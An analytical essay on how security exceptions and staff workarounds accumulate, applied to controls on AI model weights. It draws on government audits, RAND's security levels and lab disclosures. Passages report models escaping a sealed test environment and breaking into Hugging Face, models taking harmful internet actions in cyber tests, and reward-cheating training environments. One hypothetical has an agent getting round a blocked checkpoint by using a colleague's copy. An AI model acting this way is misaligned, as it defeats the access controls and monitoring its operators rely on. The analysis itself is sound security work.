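In April 2018 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs deep-space missions for NASA, discovered an intruder who had been moving around its network for about ten months. The intruder had taken some 500 megabytes of data, including two files with export-controlled information about a Mars mission. According to an audit by NASA's inspector general, *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019), the intruder got in by targeting a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, which someone had connected to the network without authorisation.

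JPL required staff to list every device in a central database. The auditors checked 13 systems and found four that JPL had not properly recorded. Eight of the 11 administrators in charge of these systems kept their own spreadsheets and copied the details into the database from time to time. One said that the database's update function sometimes failed, and that he later forgot to enter the device. So at least some of the gaps came from the database being hard to use. The auditors don't explain who connected the Raspberry Pi or why, so it may not have been a workaround.

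Repairs were also late. JPL opened a ticket for each security problem, and administrators had at most 30 days to fix it. The security plans for the 13 systems had 5,406 unresolved tickets, and 3,137 of these were more than 60 days old. One plan accounted for 5,182 of the 5,406, so the total mostly reflects a single backlog.

Administrators who needed longer could request a *lien* or a waiver. A lien postponed the repair to a stated date and was for problems that would take less than six months to fix. A waiver had no expiry date and let them leave the problem unrepaired if they put another safeguard in place. Both required approval from four people, including the head of information security. JPL's rules also called for a yearly review of each waiver.

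In October 2018 JPL had 153 open waivers, and 54 of them belonged to people who no longer worked there. Nine of the 13 systems had waivers 7 to 11 years old. None of the people responsible for the 13 systems could confirm that the annual reviews had taken place, and one didn't know that his system had waivers. Two of the old waivers excused projects from installing a program that JPL no longer used.

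JPL made waivers hard to get, but nothing happened if everyone ignored them once they were granted. The lien looks like the better design because somebody had to set an end date. But NASA OIG doesn't report how many liens ended on time, so its audit can't show that the date made a difference.

### From request to closure

Suppose the fictional interpretability researcher needs an analysis program that the protected environment doesn't have. The security review of the program will take six weeks, but she has to explain a fault in the model within three, so she asks for an exception.

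She should name in her request the program, the two checkpoints she will use it on, and the event that will end her need, here the completion of the security review. The last item is the easiest to leave out. An exception "for research flexibility" can last forever because researchers will always need flexibility.

Next, the risk should be owned by a manager with the authority to refuse her and to answer for the loss if the weights leak, not by the security officer who handles the paperwork. If 15% of staff leave each year, a particular owner has a 68% chance of leaving within seven years. The company can therefore attach the exception to the manager's post and end the exception unless the next manager accepts it within, say, two weeks.

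The owner and the security team then agree on a substitute safeguard. For the researcher, this could be a separate machine inside the protected environment that can't send anything out. A safeguard can weaken while the exception remains in force. One JPL project had a waiver from changing passwords every 90 days because it managed its accounts through a shared application. By the time of the audit, the supplier no longer supported that application, and its weaknesses let anyone with an account reach every system that used it. Someone should therefore test the safeguard at the start and at each renewal.

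An exception should expire a few days after the task is due to finish. The system has to withdraw the permission on that date, because if the date is only recorded in a spreadsheet, access continues until someone removes it. Automatic renewal also lets access continue by default, even if the holder is emailed a chance to object.

A week or so before that date, the owner should ask the researcher whether she still needs the exception and who else now relies on it. Suppose a colleague wrote a nightly evaluation in the second week that uses the unapproved program, and two other teams started reading its results. Ending the exception would now disrupt three teams, so the owner will probably renew it. The company could have prevented this by limiting the exception to named people and jobs. The colleague's evaluation would then have failed on its first night, when it was still easy to change.

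To close the exception, the company withdraws the permission, removes the program and any files it left behind, and watches the researcher do the task the ordinary way. If she can't, she again has a reason to use a workaround.

One reason exceptions become permanent is that holders don't have to do anything to keep them open. A company could ask each holder to confirm in one line every month that they still need the exception, and publish the list of open exceptions within the research department. The burden on holders has to stay small, since someone who finds the official route tiresome may use a side server and tell nobody.

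### How open exceptions accumulate

As with copies made for convenience, the number of open exceptions depends on how many the company grants and how long each one lasts. If it grants 10 a month and each lasts three months, it will have 30 open at any time.

Now suppose a third of the exceptions never close. The company grants 120 a year, so 40 more become permanent each year. The table shows how the total grows from the start of the process and compares two remedies.

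| Policy | Open after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a month, a third never close | 60 | 140 | 220 |
| 5 a month, a third never close | 30 | 70 | 110 |
| 10 a month, a tenth never close | 39 | 63 | 87 |

Granting half as many exceptions leaves fewer open at first, but closing them reliably results in a lower total after about two years. The comparison also makes refusal look better than it is, because some of the people the company refuses will find a workaround that isn't on any list of exceptions.

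The third is an assumption. JPL's figures can't replace it because the auditors counted only the waivers that were still open, not those JPL had already closed.

### Deadlines that pass without effect

Recent US audits contain more on overdue repairs than on expired waivers. Federal agencies write *remediation plans*, in which they commit to fix a known weakness by a certain date. Until then the weakness remains, much as it would under a waiver.

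The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined in *Cybersecurity* (2025) how the Department of Veterans Affairs dealt with 442 weaknesses that an outside assessor had found in five important systems. The department reported fixing 379 of them by July 2025. Two high-risk weaknesses had been open for 17 to 21 months, although the department's policy allows 60 days. GAO also describes a high-risk weakness, possibly one of these two, that was 15 months past its repair date, which nobody had updated. Staff could let a repair date pass without fixing the weakness or setting a new date.

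The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) never set a date for fixing some security weaknesses. In February 2026, its inspector general reported that staff at an inspected site had missed deadlines for several critical and high-risk weaknesses and had not written the required action plans (VA OIG, 2026). *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (VA OIG, 2026), prepared by an outside accounting firm, also reports that some weaknesses were missing from the department's remediation plans.

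The department rejected the accounting firm's 19 recommendations and said many of the actions were already under way or complete. It also said it had reduced the number of plans more than a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop, a government-technology news site. That would be a great improvement if it means staff made the repairs. But a count of old plans leaves out weaknesses that never had a plan, so the firm and the department could both be right.

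The Energy Department has a similar record. It had closed 19 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations by its fiscal 2024 evaluation, according to MeriTalk, another news site that covers government technology. In the following year's audit, DOE OIG's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), 13 of the 33 findings were repeated from earlier years. Those may well be the hardest to fix. Still, an AI company shouldn't expect its own exceptions to end just because they have an end date.

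### Expiry, renewal or no exceptions

Automatic expiry is the only usual design that ends an exception even when everyone forgets about it. Its weakness is that it can interrupt honest work at a bad moment. A permission that ends at midnight on a Friday may kill a job that has run for four days, and the researcher will remember that the next time she has to choose between requesting an exception and keeping a spare copy. The company can avoid most of this by warning her two weeks ahead and again three days ahead, ending permissions on weekday mornings, and letting running jobs finish.

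Requiring a more senior manager to renew an exception makes somebody think about it again, and makes keeping it slightly awkward for the holder. This works only when there are few exceptions. If 10 come due each month and half the holders ask for more time, a manager who spends 15 minutes on each request needs 75 minutes a month. With 100, the manager would need more than 12 hours and would probably start to sign without reading. Line managers may tolerate shadow security to keep work moving, so renewals should go to someone who would have to answer for a theft.

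A rule with no exceptions is simpler to run, and RAND describes a security level that permits none. JPL tried something like it when officials stopped authorising new waivers in July 2018. The 153 existing waivers were still open three months later, and the audit doesn't report what administrators did when they could neither make a repair nor get a waiver. An absolute rule is safe only if people can do all their legitimate work under it. A ban on taking full copies of the best model out of the protected environment could meet that condition once the environment has good tools, but a ban on running unreviewed software would fail it in the first week.

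For most controls on weights, it seems best for exceptions to expire automatically by default. The original owner could renew an exception once, and after that only a senior executive could renew it. Exceptions with no stated end, like those to the US military's ban on removable media, should not be allowed.

### Exceptions that nobody recorded

The largest exceptions may never go through the exception process. When a system wrongly refuses someone, an administrator has to change the settings, and the quickest change that works often gives access to more people or more files than it should. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied such repairs in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that the repair introduced a security error in 38.1% of the cases in that study. Xu and colleagues found that many of the errors came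 from trial and error, which they blamed largely on software that doesn't show administrators why it refused the request.

Shen and colleagues give the example of a student volunteer who needs to see one year's applications. An administrator can write a new rule for that year's folder, but it is easier to let her see every year's or add her to the staff group. They also found an online forum where the most popular answer to one access refusal was to switch off the server's access control completely. Users complain when the system refuses them but rarely when they can open too much, so nobody asks for the volunteer's extra access to be removed, and it becomes in effect an exception with no owner and no end date.

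Better information helps administrators grant safer exceptions. Shen and colleagues built a tool that shows administrators several ways to permit a refused request and what else each would allow. In a test with 20 participants and five real problems, the tool cut the share of insecure repairs from 44.0% to 2.0% and diagnosis time by 62%. The researchers were testing their own tool, and nine of the participants were graduate students, but it is encouraging that the tool improved both security and speed.

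An administrator might give an interpretability researcher access to a whole family of models when she needs only two checkpoints. The company can find such errors by comparing what people may open with what they have opened. Suppose 100 researchers can each read 60 checkpoints, for a total of 6,000 permissions, and the logs show that they used 900 of them in the past three months. The other 5,100, or 85%, increased what a thief could steal without helping anyone work that quarter.

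The company could remove unused permissions automatically, as Netflix does for its applications. It should warn people first and restore permissions quickly on request, since some tasks are done only twice a year. If restoring a permission takes a week, researchers will open files they don't need just to keep their access, and the logs will then make the permissions look necessary.

### When many people ask for the same thing

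Of the nine long-standing waivers that NASA OIG lists, five excused projects from monthly software updates or from the program that managed those updates, and two excused administrators from deleting user accounts. One of those two let administrators disable the accounts instead, because people with particular skills might return to the project.

When five projects need a waiver from the same rule, the rule probably doesn't fit their work. Staff at JPL's security centre said some older mission systems were too important to interrupt. A separate rule for such systems, requiring fewer updates but tighter limits on who could connect, might have replaced several waivers and would have been easier to check.

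An AI company could look for this by grouping requests by task and examining any task that appears three times in a quarter. Sometimes the company can meet the need without loosening the rule. If eight researchers ask to copy checkpoints to a faster machine, the company can put faster machines inside the protected environment. If they all want the same analysis program, it should move that program to the front of the queue for security review.

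The company should close the old exceptions on the same day the rule or the tools change. Otherwise it will end up with waivers like the two at JPL that were still in place after the program they applied to had ended.

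## Forecasting workarounds before restricting access to weights

A company needs some idea of the likely workarounds before it restricts access to its weights, while the design is still easy to change. By the time several researchers have asked for the same exception, they have already worked under a badly fitting control for months. No published study appears to have followed machine-learning researchers under a strict weight-access regime, so a forecast has to combine what AI companies disclose with evidence about other groups.

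### Studies that come close

*Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports interviews with AI researchers about which kinds of access to a model mattered most for their work. The paper is about people outside the companies that own the models, who can't borrow a colleague's login or use a side server.

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests what people do when they can't access a model's weights. In its sample of papers on closed models, whose developers don't share the weights, researchers did almost nothing except send the model text and study its replies. Some of them may not have wanted to do more. But staff inside a company could also respond to a slow control by dropping experiments that need the weights, and a search for unapproved copies would not reveal this.

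*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey suggesting that people rely on security labels. A model file from a stranger can contain harmful code that runs when someone opens it. Of 53 participants who looked at code for loading such a file in Keras, a software library, 44 worried about this with the library's safe mode off, but only eight did with it on. A similar setting in another library, PyTorch, reduced the number from 28 to 13. If a company calls its research environment secure, staff may likewise take fewer precautions inside it. However, the survey measured opinions about a few lines of code, not what people do at work.

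The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that looked into security at AI laboratories, had heard rumours of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone also found minimal security, so these people may have had no strict control to work around.

### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how its staff got access to weights. A researcher requested a role through an internal service called AccessManager, and more than one person had to approve it. The permission expired after a set period unless the researcher renewed it. To keep staff from relying on broad roles, OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower ones, which people then checked. OpenAI also said that research sometimes required exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate. But it gave no figures for how many requests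 staff made or how long they waited, and its systems have probably changed a great deal since.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts model files. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff soon had a limited way to run code again, but the company then had to clear the remaining jobs one at a time. Meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

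There are figures for only a few of these losses. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and restarted its largest run only on 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in September that the release of its Astra model was some weeks late. Experts told Fortune (2026) in August that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the runs it monitors. A team with a fixed computing budget would have to cut its monitored runs by about a sixth to make room for that.

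OpenAI introduced these measures to contain AI models, so they restrict researchers only indirectly. A company explaining a delay after an incident also has reason to stress how much it is giving up. Still, the statement shows that such measures can delay some work much more than other work. OpenAI moved work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) to the new environments first, and a significant number of other jobs were still on hold in mid-August. The owners of those jobs had the best reason to look for another way to run them, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did.

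Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) deals more directly with weights. Starting in April, the company reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual job. Most teams had returned by early summer. At the earlier figure of $200 an hour, 150 engineers cost about $240,000 a working day, not counting the products they would otherwise have built.

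Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks called environments. As a control, automated monitors flag any environment with a serious flaw, such as one that lets a model earn a reward by cheating. The post also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. Earlier in the year, staff had been producing environments faster than the company could check them. The reviewers may have been rushed or wrong, but Anthropic does not say how often this happened or why.

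Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make the monitoring more precise. The second step is more likely to last, because stricter criteria alone would give busy reviewers more work per flag.

Both companies probably know how many access requests their staff make, how long staff wait for each one, and how many unapproved copies are found. Even rough figures would improve a forecast more than another list of safeguards would.

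### RAND's levels for weights and for research ideas

The number of workarounds to expect depends on how strict the security regime is. RAND (2024) provides the usual scale for strictness, with five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary sign-in and password rules |
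| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with every use logged |
| 3 | Criminal groups and the company's own staff | Restricted interfaces and approval by several people |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, a ban on unauthorised devices, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network and supervision of everyone who enters |

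The change from level 2 to level 3 matters most for workarounds, because RAND does not count insiders as a threat at level 2. From level 3 on, the company tries to limit what its own researchers can do, so even an honest researcher's shortcut defeats the protection. RAND expects level 4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unachievable.

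RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Some layers never interfere with anyone's work, but any of them could block legitimate work by mistake. If each layer independently blocked 1% of legitimate jobs, two layers would block about 2% and eight would block nearly 8%.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines five matching levels for protecting the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. An insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so these controls restrict people more than files. At level 4 they include a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, reviews of what staff publish, and strict limits on foreign travel. At level 5 staff can't work remotely and may have to live on site. The strictest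 rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures add security and are costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the costs in a particular company. That depends partly on how researchers would behave, which the participants were poorly placed to predict. Most of the 20 participants were security specialists, and only one was listed under AI research. The workshop also took place in May 2025, when coding agents did less of the work than they do now. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff from leading AI companies for its 2024 report, but eight of them worked in security.

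Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can choose different security levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. A company worried mainly about weights should take that option seriously. If it also bans outside coding assistants and restricts travel, its researchers will have many more rules to resent, most of which will do little to protect the weights.

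### How AI researchers differ from the groups studied

Most of the evidence on workarounds comes from office workers, clinicians, software developers, scientists and defence staff. AI researchers resemble all of them in some ways, but several differences could raise or lower the number of workarounds.

**Machine-learning researchers can build their own tools.** A researcher can write a script in an afternoon that keeps a session open or saves a spare checkpoint, whereas a nurse can't rewrite the hospital's ordering software. This should make workarounds more common among researchers and harder to recognise, since the script looks like any other research code. The same skill could reduce workarounds if the company lets researchers add missing functions to its approved platform.

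**The weights are huge, but files derived from them can be small.** Size makes it difficult to carry a leading model out of the company unnoticed, but does much less to discourage copying within the company. A terabyte takes more than two hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second, but only 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that a link between research servers may well reach.

In one common kind of fine-tuning, the researcher leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a block of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the add-on might be two strips of 10,000 by 16, which hold 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. At that ratio, the add-on for a one-terabyte model takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on a phone. A thief can't run it without the original model, but it may still reveal what the company is working on. Charts and notes are smaller still.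 The size of the files should therefore prevent most workarounds that would take whole models outside the company, but have little effect on internal copies and small exports.

**Their deadlines are competitive.** Like the energy company's employees, AI researchers racing a rival to release a model may fear a missed deadline more than a possible leak, so competition should increase workarounds, mostly in bursts. Competing developers also differ in their security commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have committed to securing their weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Researchers who can't bear one company's controls may move to a company with fewer. The first company would then record fewer workarounds, although its controls would be no easier to use.

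**Many staff believe in the purpose of the restrictions.** Anthropic says that many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. People who worry about the technology have a better reason to protect weights than an office worker has to change a password every month, which should reduce casual workarounds. But a researcher who thinks her safety experiment could prevent a disaster may justify a workaround because she considers a two-day wait more dangerous than an extra copy of the weights. Scientists at the weapons laboratories also cared about secrets but disputed what needed protection. The overall effect is therefore hard to predict.

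**Coding agents act with the permissions of the staff who run them.** Suppose the fictional interpretability researcher tells an agent to finish a comparison overnight. The system blocks the agent from loading one of the checkpoints, so the agent searches the cluster and uses a copy that a colleague left in a temporary folder. This isn't strictly a workaround, because the researcher never decided to depart from a control, but the company has the same problem.

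Some evidence supports this concern. Anthropic says that its internal use of agents had grown beyond what traditional access controls and monitoring could handle. In cybersecurity tests, its models were willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to complete a narrow task, although Anthropic had removed some of their safeguards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show users information that they aren't allowed to see.

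AI agents will probably increase workarounds, because they can try many ways around a control in a minute while nobody is watching. They could also remove some of the friction that leads staff to use workarounds, since an agent can write the justification for access, wait for approval and start the job overnight. To get that benefit safely, the company could give each agent its own, narrower permissions and make it stop and report when the system refuses a request.

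### A worked forecast

A simple forecast multiplies three quantities:

*workarounds a week = access requests × share delayed × share of delayed requests that staff work round*

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers make 1,000 requests a week, 10% of them wait more than a day, and 5% of those delays lead to a workaround. The company should expect 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05, or five workarounds a week. If it approves 90% of requests in advance, for example by letting named teams run listed comparisons without asking, only 100 a week still need a decision. If the other two percentages stay the same, the forecast falls to one workaround every two weeks.

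The 5% is the least certain input. The table varies it from 1% to 20%.

| Share of delayed requests that staff work round | Every request needs approval | 90% of requests approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 a week | 1 every ten weeks |
| 5% | 5 a week | 1 every two weeks |
| 20% | 20 a week | 2 a week |

Even 20% may be too low for long waits. The energy company's survey can't show whether it is, because it didn't offer waiting as an answer. A company could get a better figure by sampling delayed requests from its own logs and asking each researcher what they did in the meantime.

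The benefit of advance approval depends heavily on which requests it covers. Routine requests are the easiest to approve in advance, but they may never have waited long. If all 100 delayed requests in the first calculation were unusual, approving the 900 routine requests in advance would still leave 100 delayed requests and five workarounds a week. The company should therefore start with the requests that wait longest and ask which of them it could safely allow under fixed limits.

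Faster decisions can reduce workarounds as much as giving permission in advance. If the company still reviews all 1,000 requests but delays 1% of them instead of 10%, the forecast is again one workaround every two weeks. Two-person approval makes fast decisions harder because a request waits until both people are free. With job submission, researchers send code to run beside the weights and receive only the results, so most tasks need no request for a copy.

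A forecast based on an average week underestimates workarounds in the weeks before a deadline. Suppose weekly requests double to 2,000, overloaded approvers take more than a day to answer 20% of them, and researchers bypass the approval process for 15% of those. That makes 60 workarounds in one week, twelve times the usual number. Extra approvers for that week would cost little by comparison.

The forecast also leaves out people who never submit a request. A researcher who expects a long wait may go straight to a side server, especially if other controls have already used up her compliance budget. If researchers do this for 20 tasks a week, the true total is 25 workarounds, but the request system records only the delays that led to five of them. If agents make ten times as many requests as people did and the shares stay the same, the forecast rises from five workarounds a week to 50.

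Even a few workarounds a week can leave many copies in unsafe places. If each workaround creates one copy that lasts six months, five a week will eventually leave 130 copies in place at any time, and one every two weeks will leave 13. Stealing just one of them could be enough for a thief if it is a late checkpoint. A company can therefore use the forecast to choose between designs, but not to establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

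### Predictions that a company can test

A company should write down its predictions before the controls start, because almost any outcome looks obvious afterwards. Predictions about rare events take a long time to check. If workarounds happen independently at an average of one every two weeks, a company that detects them all still has about a 5% chance of seeing none in six weeks. If it detects only half of them, it has to wait 12 weeks for the chance of seeing none to fall that low.

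Researchers should see the predictions and help correct them, since they know which tasks the designers have forgotten. Evidence from other industries offers some support for this. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US systems of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that compliance is more likely when rules are proportionate to the risk and the affected parties have a say in them. However, it studied how organisations respond to regulators, so the finding may not fully apply to how employees respond to their own security team.

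The confidence ratings below are judgements. A high rating means that evidence from several groups agrees and nothing about AI researchers seems likely to reverse the pattern. A low rating means that the prediction is based mostly on reasoning.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waits for access will cause more workarounds than brief sign-in checks | Staff at the energy company shared passwords because changing permissions took so long | High | Unapproved copies are as common after quick approvals as after slow ones |
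| Researchers will keep more unapproved full copies on internal servers than outside the company | The size of the weights, and the speed of internal networks | High | Searches find more full copies on personal or outside storage |
| Approvers will start to accept requests with little thought (habituation) | Testers of Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts; Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags | High | After six months, approvers still refuse most test requests that look dangerous |
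| Workarounds will cluster before deadlines | Energy company staff put a deadline ahead of a possible breach | Moderate | The number per 100 tasks is the same in deadline weeks and ordinary weeks |
| Faster access will reduce workarounds more than harsher penalties will | Employees in Kirlappos's thesis said quick access reduced password sharing | Moderate | Teams with faster access make as many unapproved copies as teams with only stricter penalties |
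| Researchers will give up some experiments instead of working round the control | Papers on closed models rarely went beyond prompting, as CSET found | Moderate | Teams run as many experiments on the weights, and as many kinds, as before |
| Small derived files will leave by unapproved routes more often than full weights | Staff in several studies used USB sticks or outside services for files they needed quickly | Moderate | Investigators find mostly whole checkpoints among unapproved exports |
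| Agents will cause a growing share of departures, often without their users' knowledge | Anthropic's use of agents outgrew its access controls; many Claude Code users wrote very broad permission rules | Low | A year of logs traces nearly all departures to choices that people made themselves |
| Researchers' belief in the purpose will reduce casual copying but not copying for urgent safety work | Weapons scientists valued secrecy but disputed what needed it | Low | Safety teams make fewer unapproved copies than other teams facing the same delays |
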